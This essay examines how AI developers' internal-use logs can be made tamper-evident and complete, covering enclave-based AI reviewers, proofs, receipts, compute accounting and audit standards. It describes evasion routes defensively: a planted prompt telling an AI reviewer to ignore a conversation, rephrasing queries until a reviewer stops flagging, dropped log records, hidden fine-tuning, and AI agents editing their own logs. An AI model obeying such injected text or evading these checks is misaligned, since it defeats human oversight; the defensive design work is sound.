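Nobody knows how to write "this conversation looks like a plot" as an equation. A person or an AI model has to read the conversation and judge it. An enclave makes it possible for an AI reviewer to do this without showing the text to the auditor:

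1. The company and the auditor inspect an audit program and publish its fingerprint.
2. The program starts in an enclave. The auditor supplies a fresh random number for the processor to include in its signed report, so the company can't reuse an old report.
3. Enough escrow holders to meet the threshold check the report and let that enclave decrypt the records.
4. The program recomputes the root of the log and compares it with a witnessed checkpoint. Without this step, the company could give an honest program a doctored log.
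5. The program reads the records, signs its finding and erases everything else.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar design for public funding agencies that use a language model to help score proposals. Applicants shouldn't see the scoring rules, or they would tailor their proposals to the model, but an appeals board should be able to check that the agency used the model and rules it had declared. For each proposal, the enclave signs a bundle containing the model's output, a timestamp, and fingerprints of the submitted file, the cleaned text, the model and the rules.

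An AI developer's bundle could contain the checkpoint, the question, the reviewer's fingerprint and the answer. Leadership that disliked an answer couldn't then rerun the audit with a more lenient model and present the result as the agreed reviewer's. Bicakci stresses that the bundle doesn't show that the model judged well; the enclave's signatures would be valid even if the findings were bad.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running AI safety tests in enclaves, so that outsiders can confirm which model was tested. But a program's fingerprint is of little use to an outsider who can't inspect the program. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a remedy for secret software, in which a language model inside an enclave looks for flaws in the code and releases a score tied to the code's fingerprint.

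#### How well an AI auditor does

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) tested an AI auditor on the code behind 21 computer science papers. An outside party sent questions, the auditor searched the code, and a filter allowed only four replies: true, false, unsure or error. The outside party's software then combined the replies into a verdict.

Two of the five main questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. When Rowstron supplied a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 verdicts on these questions were correctly "no". The other three questions were about the quality of the code. The code was the same in both runs, but 18 of the 63 verdicts on its quality changed. Rowstron found that these tended to be borderline cases. Whether an employee's conversation looks like a plot will often be borderline too, so an auditor should probably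 run the reviewer several times before acting on its verdict.

The experiment only emulated an enclave. It also used Google's Gemini 3 Pro over the internet, so the code left the protected machine. A developer couldn't accept that for its own log, so it would need to run a strong model inside the enclave.

#### Limiting what the answers reveal

A dishonest auditor could extract secrets one question at a time. Rowstron therefore limits a session to about 40 questions. Each answer is one of four possible replies and so carries at most 2 bits. A session therefore reveals at most about 80 bits, too few to extract a 256-bit encryption key.

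Eighty bits is still more than enough to identify a person. At a developer with 5,000 employees, an auditor could find the one who asked about whistleblower protection with 13 yes-or-no questions, each halving the list of candidates, because 2<sup>13</sup> is 8,192. Limiting the number of questions is therefore not enough, and somebody also has to approve each question.

Staff and the company should also be able to see what has left the enclave. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for commercial AI services in which nothing derived from a user's data can leave the enclave until a second enclave has logged the exact content, the recipient and the reason. This added 0.44% to the time an AI agent took to complete its tasks. In tests, all 13,402 requests that the agent sent to outside tools matched a logged entry. The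 logging enclave handled about 880 short entries a second, more than seven times the illustrative developer's 116 records.

OpenAI is already applying a related idea to its customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that reviews related requests together and shows OpenAI's staff only the category and severity of an alert. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention. If OpenAI's approach works for customers, outsiders could in principle use something similar to review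 OpenAI's own staff. Shiina and colleagues note that OpenAI hasn't yet settled how much many small alerts reveal in total.

### When the audited company owns the machines

Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken the protection of its enclaves. This is a bigger problem for an audit than for an ordinary cloud customer, whose main worry may be a remote hacker or a curious administrator. An AI developer under audit may own the building, employ hardware experts and have months to work undisturbed. If it extracted the key that signs enclave reports, it could run any program on an ordinary computer and sign a clean finding, and the auditor would see a valid signature and the right fingerprint.

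Shiina and colleagues assume that the hardware is secure and that the provider avoids misconduct its users could detect, for fear of losing their trust. The second assumption is reasonable for a business selling a service, but much less so for leadership trying to hide an attempt to seize power.

The simplest remedy is to put the enclave in the building of a custodian, who already has an encrypted copy of the log, so that the developer's staff would never touch it. The risk would then be to confidentiality, because a custodian that broke the enclave could read the records. Bicakci suggests using enclaves from more than one manufacturer when the stakes are high. If two makes of processor had to produce the same answer, someone would need to break both to falsify a count, but breaking either would expose the text.

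Everyone also has to trust the chip manufacturers, which could certify a fake enclave, so a developer that designs its own chips shouldn't use them for its own audit.

The text in a log can manipulate an AI reviewer even if the hardware is intact. For example, an employee could add a sentence to a prompt telling any later reviewer to ignore the conversation. Bicakci's design strips hidden text and records suspicious instructions, but it can't catch every trick. Rowstron accepts that some attacks will succeed and relies on a signed transcript as evidence, which helps only if somebody later has a reason to examine it.

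### Comparing the two routes at 10 million records a day

Both routes take less computation if the log stores a separate commitment for each field, because a proof about the model version then doesn't have to cover 20 kB of text. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proposes a similar design for clinical trials and finance. Each event gets a fixed number of hashes, typically 8 to 12, and a signature. Every entry is the same length, so the length doesn't reveal the event's size.

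Making an entry took 28.4 microseconds on one processor thread, so a day of the illustrative log would take under five minutes. Each entry's twelve hashes and signature take up 448 bytes, or about 4.5 GB a day. Kao lets the designer decide how to prepare each field. A developer would have to add a random number to every field to prevent people from guessing its contents from the hash.

| | Zero-knowledge proofs | Enclave with a fixed program | Enclave with an AI reviewer |
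|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must trust | The cryptography and, in some systems, the setup | The chip maker and whoever holds the machine | The same, and the model's judgment |
| Daily cost | Probably a few processor-hours for a count; about 350 machines if every record needs a general proof | About one server, to read 200 GB | About 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or $4,000 at an assumed 10 cents per million |
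| Suitable questions | Counts, limits and matches with a list | Anything a programmer can define exactly | Questions of judgment, such as whether a conversation looks like a plot |

The figure of 350 machines assumes three seconds per proof on a computer like the one Frankle and colleagues used in 2018. Newer methods should be faster, and most questions don't need a proof for every record. If the developer ran 1,000 jobs a day and it took two minutes to prove that each job used registered weights, two such machines could produce each day's proofs. The proofs of approvals would need some extra programming, because Frankle and colleagues implemented only proofs that values match, not proofs that one number is larger than another.

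In principle, the company could also prove in zero knowledge that an agreed AI reviewer had read every record and flagged none. Bicakci thinks such proofs still take far too much computation for large language models. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the computation for commercial services by checking only a few answers. The provider commits to its model, and an auditor posing as an ordinary user sends random queries, then immediately reveals its identity and demands proof that the committed model produced the replies. An auditor with a staff account could test an internal model in the same way. This would help detect records that name registered weights when different ones ran, which is a weakness in the third audit question.

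For the three questions at the start of this section, proofs seem better because they work even if the company owns every machine. An enclave is worth its extra risks when answering the question requires judgment. Both methods give correct answers only if the records are accurate.

### What nobody thought to ask

An agreed list of questions will miss anything its writers didn't foresee. Anthropic's search in July 2026 is an example. Before OpenAI disclosed its own incident, an auditor would probably not have asked whether a simulated hacking exercise had reached the real internet, but a person browsing the transcripts might have noticed.

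One answer is to open the log in stages:

1. The AI reviewer reads everything in the enclave and reports only how many records it flagged, by category and severity.
2. For serious categories, the auditor receives the flagged records' dates, models and job numbers, without names or text.
3. If these still look worrying, the escrow holders open the flagged conversations for a human investigator.
4. Names and surrounding conversations require a further decision, with a written reason.

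OpenAI's system for customers has a similar last step, in which a customer who disputes an alert can choose to share the underlying content. For an insider log, outsiders would have to make that choice, because the person under suspicion might run the company.

If the reviewer flagged 0.01% of records, that would be 1,000 a day. Two or three people could read them all at 480 records each per day. Almost all the flagged conversations would still be innocent because real plots are rare, so the second stage should remove as many innocent ones as possible before anyone sees the text.

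The list of questions can also grow, because the encrypted records remain available. The company shouldn't have a veto over new questions, but it should be able to object if one would expose a trade secret or a person. Each new program has a new fingerprint, which the auditors and escrow holders must approve. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates and appeals among the challenges of such systems.

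An insider with a copy of the reviewer is a more serious problem. The company has to inspect the audit program to be sure it doesn't leak, but a plotter with a copy can rephrase a request until the reviewer stops flagging it. Bicakci's solution for grant applicants would also work here. The company could inspect the code that limits what leaves the enclave, while the auditors kept the reviewer's instructions secret and published only a commitment to them. The auditors could open that commitment a year later to let the company check that nobody had used the audit to look for whistleblowers.

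The auditors should also open a random sample of the records that the reviewer did not flag, to look for patterns it doesn't recognize. People with broad access can follow up on surprises in ways that a list of questions doesn't allow. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes METR and three other outside organizations working in a secure environment on the company's premises. Such assessors could suggest new questions for the automated audit, which can cover far more of the log than they could read.

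## Catching use that never reaches the log

Every structure described so far protects existing records. Checkpoints can show an auditor that the log hasn't shrunk since an earlier date, but not that it ever matched what people did, because a query has no mathematical link to the log until a program records it.

Completeness can fail in at least four ways, described below. In three of them, a use leaves no record, and in the fourth it leaves an incorrect one. The log passes every check for tampering in all four cases.

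| Gap | Example at the illustrative developer | What an auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt accounts | An executive's account reaches the model by a route that sends nothing to the log | A valid log that never mentions the account |
| Copies run elsewhere | Somebody copies the weights to a machine outside the logged cluster | A valid log of the original model only |
| Records dropped under load | The logging server runs out of memory during a burst of activity | A valid log with slightly fewer records |
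| False entries | An agent runs under a colleague's name, with "routine evaluation" as its purpose | A valid record that points to the wrong person |

### An alleged exemption at a US agency

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) investigates unfair labor practices in the United States. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, who worked on its cloud systems, told Congress that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had obtained accounts there outside the normal record-keeping. His sworn declaration, included in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025), describes a call on 3 March. On that call, an assistant chief information officer passed on someone else's instruction to keep no logs or records of DOGE's new accounts, so Berulis's account of the instruction is secondhand.

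According to the declaration, DOGE required "tenant owner" accounts, which have higher privileges than the chief information officer's account and can hide, redirect or delete logs. Berulis's own strongest access lasted at most an hour and required a reason and an approval. The agency had auditor roles with limited access, but Berulis says the suggestion to use those instead was not open to discussion.

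Two days after the call, Berulis found a large section of records missing and a network monitoring tool switched off. The remaining clues came from other systems. Network equipment showed a spike in outgoing data, and the cloud bill had grown 8% in a month although the report listed no new resources.

The agency denies the central claim. In NPR's *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025), its acting press secretary said DOGE had neither requested nor received access, and that an internal investigation had found no breach. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined 16 April to 25 July 2025. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) reports no sign-ins by the two DOGE team members assigned to the agency, and that agency officials dated DOGE's first contact to 15 April. GAO didn't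 review March, to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the agency's inspector general, which was still open in July 2026, according to a Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026). The public record therefore doesn't show whether the unlogged accounts existed.

The agency had deleted the DOGE team members' accounts on individual systems before GAO asked to see them, so GAO couldn't verify how much access those accounts had given. The Wired excerpt describes this as the loss of all records of what DOGE had accessed and when. GAO reported a narrower loss, because it could still check the sign-in logs of the main accounts used to reach those systems.

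If Berulis is right, hashing the agency's logs would not have helped, because there were no log entries to hash. The leads came from a traffic meter and an invoice, which record activity even when no one logs it. An AI developer could also send a record outside the company whenever somebody creates an account or changes its rights. Auditors could then check the accounts with access to a model against those in the log. But an administrator with the highest rights could disable that reporting too, then create an account, use it and delete it between two checks. A stronger approach is to make the model unusable unless its use is recorded.

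### No receipt, no answer

The earlier proposal to hold back a model's answer until witnesses have signed is one version of this idea. A faster version relies on signed receipts from the log:

1. The model server receives a query, encrypts a record of it and sends the record to a log outside the company.
2. The log stores the record and returns a receipt with the record's number and hash.
3. The server checks the signature and the hash, and only then runs the model.
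4. The server sends the answer to the log in the same way and releases it to the user after a second receipt arrives.

An exempt account gains nothing if the server applies the rule to every account. But the rule is a few lines of software on the company's own server. An administrator may be able to switch it off, and the leadership can replace it. The rule is harder to evade if the logging party also holds something the server needs.

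#### Keypad's remote keys

*Keypad* (Geambasu, John and colleagues, 2011) describes such a system for lost laptops. A hospital that loses a laptop wants to know whether anybody opened the patient files. Ordinary encryption keeps no record of this, so a thief who finds the password can read the files without leaving a trace. Keypad encrypts each file with its own key and keeps the keys on a remote server. When someone opens a file, the laptop requests the key, and the server records the file's identifier and the time before sending it. The laptop erases the key soon afterwards. Even a thief who has the password and uses different software can't read a protected file without creating a log entry.

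Asking for a key at every access would be slow, so Keypad lets the laptop keep recently used keys for a short time. In one test, Geambasu and colleagues compiled a large program over a simulated mobile network with a 300-millisecond delay. The job took 79.4 minutes when keys expired after one second and 9.2 minutes when they expired after 100 seconds. But with the 100-second expiry, if the laptop disappeared at 18:00:00, the owner has to treat every file opened since 17:58:20 as exposed, because the thief might have taken its key from memory.

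An AI developer could encrypt its model weights and leave the key with an outside logging party. Any machine loading the model would have to request the key, so a stolen copy of the encrypted weights would be useless on its own. However, Geambasu and colleagues do not guarantee that repeat accesses are logged once an adversary has opened a file, and this matters much more for a model than for a tax return. One key request would produce one record, such as "cluster 4 loaded build 31 at 08:00". Whoever controls cluster 4 could then run a million queries without creating another record, or copy the decrypted weights and never need the key again.

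The logging party should therefore release the key only to an enclave running an inspected program that requires a receipt for each query and keeps the weights inside. This is probably the strongest arrangement available, though the doubts about enclaves on company-owned hardware still apply.

#### Larch's split secrets

*Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (Dauterman, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes Larch, a system in which a log service takes part in every login. Larch splits the secret behind a user's online account between the user's device and the log service. To log in, the two run a joint calculation that gives the device a valid credential and the service an encrypted record. An attacker who takes over the device can't get the credential without leaving that record.

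The log service can't log in by itself, and the website the user is visiting is hidden from it. For the strongest type of login, the device must give the service a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted record names the right website, which prevents the device from encrypting junk. An AI developer's outside log could require a similar proof for short fields such as the employee and the model version, though a proof covering a whole 20 kB record would take more computation.

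How many logins Larch is sure to record depends on the type of credential. With security keys, the device and the log service must jointly make a new signature for each login, so the log covers every login. With passwords, the device learns the password the first time, and an attacker can then reuse it without the log service, so only the attacker's first login is certain to appear. Decrypted model weights can be reused in the same way as a password, while requiring a separate signature for each query resembles using a security key.

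The main difficulty in moving Larch to an AI developer is that it is designed to protect users from a thief who has their device, and it relies on the website to check credentials honestly. At a developer, the model server takes the website's place, and the leadership controls that server. Requiring a joint signature would prevent a rogue employee or someone with a stolen laptop from querying a model unrecorded, but not executives who could tell the server to accept queries without one.

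#### What waiting costs

A receipt is only useful if the record survives. If a logging server returns a receipt while the record is still in memory, a power failure before the record reaches disk will erase it, and an insider could cause that failure deliberately. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how waiting until each record is on disk affects performance. In the prototype, every receipt shows whether the record was already safely stored when the server issued the receipt.

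| Mode, with four parallel workers | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Signed receipt, record not yet safe on disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Signed receipt after the write to disk | 16 ms | About 242 |

Nobody would notice a 16-millisecond delay before an answer that takes several seconds, but the limit of 242 writes a second is more serious. The illustrative developer makes 116 queries a second on average, so separate receipts for each query and its answer would need 232 writes a second, which leaves almost no room for busy hours. Adding workers doesn't help, because the prototype writes one record at a time to keep them in order. With eight workers, the rate stayed about the same and the delay doubled to 32 milliseconds.

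Beshane ran the tests on a single Apple M4 Pro computer, and server storage may be faster. Writing records in batches should also solve most of the problem. Writing a batch every 50 milliseconds would put about 12 records in each batch and require only 20 writes a second.

If a write to the log fails, Beshane's prototype stops rather than continuing with a gap in the numbering. A developer should probably do the same for its riskiest models, although anyone who could disrupt the log could then halt work on those models. Dauterman and colleagues suggest spreading trust over several log services so that one outage doesn't lock users out. Beshane's guarantee doesn't cover requests that bypass the guarded point in the program.

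### Records that vanish under load

Records can also disappear without anyone intending it. In Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, the logs record system calls, the requests that programs make to a computer's operating system. A busy machine makes so many of these that the logging software may run out of room and discard some. Zhao and colleagues measured the share that four loggers lost in stress tests with 16 parallel threads:

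| Logger | Tamper-evident | Simulated mail server | File search | Compiling Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 93.92% | 97.96% | 30.92% |
| eAudit with signing added | Yes | 35.67% | 48.90% | 9.75% |
| eAudit | No | 1.94% | 2.65% | 0.00% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0.37% | 1.91% | 0.00% |

Adding cryptography to eAudit, an ordinary logger, raised the share of records it lost on the mail server test from about 2% to 36%. Tamper protection can therefore cause a logger to lose far more records than an insider would dare to delete. QuickLog2 lost the most records because it builds on Linux's standard audit tool, which discards records when it falls behind.

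Nitro, Zhao and colleagues' own design, runs small programs inside the operating system's kernel. It computes an authentication code for each record immediately and then replaces the key, as in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme. Each processor core has its own key, so the cores don't wait for one another. Records that have a code can safely stay in memory for a while, so Nitro moves them out in bulk, with timers of 0.2 seconds and one second, whereas eAudit makes many small transfers. Nitro also encrypts the intermediate codes it stores, so an intruder can't cut off the newest records and pass off an old code as the latest.

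Nitro lost at most 2.17% of records across all seven stress tests. A log of staff queries faces a much lighter load, at 116 records a second, so losses on this scale would be surprising. The figures are more relevant to a developer that also logs every command its coding agents run. If a log received 10 million records a day, a 2.17% loss would be 217,000 records a day, and an insider who knew about the weakness could start a heavy job just before doing something they wanted to hide.

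Even light loads can cause losses if several programs write to the same file. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a log of AI agents' actions. When the test cases ran one after another, the log captured every step. With programs writing at the same time, records disappeared without any error message:

| Programs writing at once | Records lost | Records lost after the repair |
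|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The tests also left 12 half-written lines, which the software silently skipped when it read the log. Jing repaired the fault by letting only one program write at a time and forcing each record onto the disk, which made each write take about 4.5 times as long. A developer with dozens of agents per employee could easily have the same fault, and a test with a single user would never reveal it.

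Hash chains usually don't reveal records lost before they reach the log, because the software computes the chain from the records that arrive. Numbering requests at the source would expose these losses. If session 7f3a numbers its own requests and the log holds 1 to 147 and 149 to 212, then request 148 is missing. A closing record with the total number of requests would expose a loss at the end of the session. The auditor can also compare the log with counters on the model servers. In normal operation the two should agree almost exactly, so even a small, steady difference deserves an explanation.

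### Records that name the wrong person or purpose

Beshane's prototype records the user identity, model identity and time that the calling program supplies, without checking them. Many logs work this way, and an insider can exploit this by using a shared account, a colleague's unlocked computer or an agent that somebody else started.

A developer can make impersonation harder by having each employee's security key sign a hash of the request. An administrator then couldn't invent a query in an employee's name or attribute a real one to someone else. An employee can't reasonably touch a security key for each query when an agent makes 2,000 a day, so the employee would sign once to start the session, and the log would list later queries as the agent's.

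Staff can also help with the checking. Larch lets users download and decrypt their whole login history, because they are the most likely to recognize a login that wasn't theirs. A developer could send every employee a weekly summary, for example "You started 31 agent sessions, two of them between midnight and 5 a.m." An employee who was asleep at those times would have reason to report the two sessions. Website owners find false certificates in much the same way.

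A signature can't show that a stated purpose is true, but other fields can sometimes contradict it. A job labeled "evaluation" should leave the model unchanged, so if the fingerprint of the model's weights is 9c1e… at the start and e08b… at the end, the job was training. There may be nothing to compare for a query. An employee who gives "security testing" as the reason for asking about a software flaw may be telling the truth, and a reviewer will have to look at what the employee did next.

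### Counting accelerator-hours

Receipts don't reveal jobs run on a machine that bypasses the receipt system. But running a model takes computing power, and a company can't use more accelerator-hours than it has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did, lets outsiders verify the entries, and shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The paper is about treaties between countries, but the same method can test an AI developer's job log.

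Suppose the illustrative developer has 10,000 accelerators. They provide 10,000 × 24 = 240,000 accelerator-hours a day. If the logged jobs add up to 235,000, then 5,000 hours, or about 2%, have no explanation. At a realistic 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the missing hours could perform

5,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 7.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a day

or about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> in a month. OpenAI needed roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> to train GPT-3, its largest model of 2020. A gap of 2% could therefore hide most of a GPT-3 every month, though such a run would be tiny beside those that produce current models.

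A gap of this size could easily have honest causes, such as failed chips, crashed jobs and machines waiting for work. The developer should therefore also log idle time and repairs, and auditors should check the total against a source other than the job scheduler. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests electricity meters on the units that power each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect the meters.

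#### Why small jobs stay hidden

Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with a little extra training, needs far less computation. Eight accelerators running for a day use 192 accelerator-hours, or 0.08% of the developer's capacity. That is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 660 million word fragments, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per word fragment. An insider who wanted to remove a model's safety training or give it a hidden loyalty would probably need much less.

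Suppose the unexplained hours average 5,000 a day and typically vary by 500 in either direction. One extra job of 192 hours is well within that variation. If somebody ran such a job every day, the average would rise by 192 hours, and the auditor could detect the change after about four weeks, because the uncertainty in a 27-day average is 500 / √27, or 96 hours, half the size of the increase. This works only if the auditor knows the average from before the jobs began. If an insider had run them since the first day, the baseline would already include them.

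Compute accounting cannot detect single queries. Generating a thousand word fragments with the same model takes about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, or a third of a second on one accelerator. The method can therefore support a claim that nobody secretly trained a large model, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an executive asked an existing model fifty questions.

A company could also hide work inside the jobs it declares. If job 90,412 needed only 30 of its 36 hours, the company could use the job's 512 accelerators for other work in the remaining six, and the log would record those 3,072 accelerator-hours as part of the declared job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends checking how efficiently the chips ran. An auditor can use a job's model, data and code to estimate how many operations it needs, or rerun part of the job and measure them.

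### Checking declared jobs against the machines

Early proposals put the second record inside the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to check whether anyone is breaking an agreement on large training runs. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, and developers would keep enough information about each run to prove to inspectors how they produced those weights. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of a hidden one. Inspectors would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly collect a large number.

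Random snapshots are more likely to catch big jobs than small ones. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, a 36-hour run on 512 chips would leave about 77. A one-day fine-tuning job on eight chips would leave 0.8 on average, and about 45% of such jobs would leave none.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, object that on-chip records and network taps require trust in hardware that the operator controls. They prefer sensors that outsiders can attach to the power supply. Large training runs draw power in a recognizable rhythm, because about once a second the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. In simulations, their method used a meter that took only two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of training runs in a data center that was supposed to be answering queries, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

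Those results come from a mathematical model of a data center and concern its main run, which takes 90% of the computing power. Four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. Kimpson and colleagues treat these smaller jobs as background, which would also include an insider's fine-tuning job.

A sensor on each accelerator can detect much smaller jobs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson taught a detector to recognize only the declared work, which was answering queries and sitting idle, and to flag anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with queries, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

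This is a good result for a first test, but the false alarm rate is too high for a large cluster. One false alarm every 8.8 hours on each of 10,000 accelerators would be about 27,000 a day, though the rate is uncertain because it rests on a single alarm. The test model also had only 168 million parameters, and the detector's task was to find training on a chip that should have been doing none. Developers train models legitimately all the time, so the method suits clusters logged as only answering queries, though it can't tell a logged query from an unlogged one.

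The detector also depends on accurate examples of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the examples, the alarm sounded almost continuously whenever the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. When the examples included training, the detector could miss hidden training and raise no alarm. Auditors should therefore choose and supervise the jobs in the reference recording.

#### Rerunning part of a job

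An auditor can also repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. *SciCheck* (2026) explains why this is harder for training than for most calculations. Two runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting points end with different weights, and both are valid, so the auditor has no single correct answer to compare with. *SciCheck* instead tests whether a run's saved snapshots look like those of a genuine run of the declared procedure.

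A developer can make the comparison stricter by logging the random starting values and saving the weights at intervals. The auditor then picks a short stretch of training, loads the weights saved at its start, repeats it and checks that the result very closely matches the weights saved at its end. Small rounding differences between machines may prevent an exact match. Repeating 1% of job 90,412 would take 184 accelerator-hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes running these checks in a data center that both sides trust not to leak the code and data.

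Rerunning a declared job checks whether it matches its record, so it can expose a false label or a padded job. Rerunning can't find a job that nobody declared, so the auditor also needs the totals of hours and electricity.

#### Traffic, and machines outside the company

Network equipment can provide a total for queries, as the traffic meter did for Berulis. If the equipment in front of the model servers counts 230 GB of queries and answers in a day and the log holds 200 GB, up to 1.5 million records may be missing. Compression and repeated transmissions would affect the comparison, so the auditor would first have to learn the normal ratio of traffic to logged data. Fifty unlogged queries would total about 1 MB, which is too little to detect this way.

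Traffic is more useful for detecting the theft of a model. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 TB, as much data as five days of all the developer's queries and answers. A limit on outgoing data, with a meter that an outsider reads, would force a thief to copy the weights over weeks or carry them out on a drive. Use of a stolen copy on rented machines elsewhere won't appear in the developer's meters or job records, so the auditor's best chance is to catch the copy as it leaves.

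## What AI developers are asked to do about log integrity, and what they have disclosed

The methods described so far all need some cooperation from the developer, and the main documents that advise or bind AI developers call for very little of it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), drafted with input from security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes how a developer could withstand the most capable state hackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of outside audit. Delaney and colleagues list what developers should report to regulators about internal use, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) makes similar recommendations, including for public reports. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models applies to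 the developers that sign it.

| Document | Logs of internal use | Tamper evidence | Copies or witnesses outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | Only a log of which code the chips run | "tamper-evident logging", for that log alone | Not requested |
| Delaney and colleagues | Developers report "whether all interactions are logged" | Not requested | Not requested |
| Charnock and colleagues | "interaction logging" is an example of a safeguard to disclose | Not in the main text | Not in the main text |
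| Brundage and colleagues | Samples of logs from the second level up | "Tamper-evident logging across infrastructure", at the fourth level | Not specified |
| EU code of practice | Not in the provisions on internal use that Delaney and colleagues cite | Not in those provisions | Not in those provisions |

### The SL5 draft

The draft SL5 standard calls for tamper-evident logging only for attestation, the process by which a chip proves which code it is running. Such a log would help an auditor check the code fingerprint in a compute job's record, but it would contain no staff queries. The draft adds requirements to ten of NIST's families of security controls, and audit logging isn't one of them. This omission is partly deliberate, because Thiergart and colleagues started with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and expect developers to apply most existing high-security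 controls as well. NIST's AU-9, on protecting logs, is one of those controls.

They began with slow measures because a company can't add them at short notice. Logging also needs to start early, because a developer that starts in November can't recover what its staff asked in March.

The SL5 design would also make witnesses harder to use. It isolates the network for the most sensitive work from all outside networks, so the logging server couldn't send out a checkpoint every minute. A checkpoint is short enough to print, so somebody could carry one out every hour, but the latest hour of records could still be edited without detection. A device that lets data flow only outwards would be faster, but it would need an exception to the isolation rule.

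A custodian's copy poses more of a problem because the log is so large that a thief could smuggle out a model's weights disguised as encrypted log files. The developer might have to keep the copy in a locked room on its own secure site, and so lose much of the protection the copy offers against the developer's leadership.

Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer can accredit its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It provides almost no assurance against a level 4 insider, because the security officer works for the leadership.

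### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues ask for much more, but they do not expect it soon. The dates below are their estimates from January 2026, and those for levels 3 and 4 assume that significant investment begins quickly.

| Audit level | Records the auditor receives | What the auditor could still miss | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly written statements by the company | Any intentional concealment | Already |
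| 2 | Samples of training and testing logs; records of how the company allocated compute | Long-running concealment and undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Detailed logs and compute accounts with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

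They recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 2, auditors assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. A log meant to expose the company's own leadership can't rely on that assumption.

Level 4 also includes hardware checks, unannounced inspections and formally verified software (software mathematically proven to do what its designers specified), so the whole package will probably take years. But basic log protection doesn't need to wait for the rest, because free software for Merkle-tree logs already exists. An auditor at level 2 could ask for a checkpoint every hour and an inclusion proof with each sampled record. This wouldn't show that the log was complete, but it would stop the company from editing old records once it learned which ones the auditor wanted.

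The extra cost would probably be small compared with the cost of the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $1 million or more for a level 2 audit and several million dollars a year for level 3 or 4.

### Disclosure rules and the law

Delaney and colleagues want developers to describe their logging in a confidential annex, because monitoring details could help a malicious insider evade it. Secrecy makes sense for the rules that decide which conversations to flag, but it matters less for the integrity of the log, which shouldn't depend on it. For example, a company could announce that seven named organizations countersign its log every minute without helping anyone alter the log.

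Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify a developer's report, but argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written statement can be used against the company if it turns out to be wrong. This argument is plausible for routine reporting but less convincing for leaders who are hiding something serious, because one more false statement would add little to their risk.

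California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Logs are a form of oversight, so this description could reasonably include what stops a developer's AI agents from editing their own logs. But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the developer's plan.

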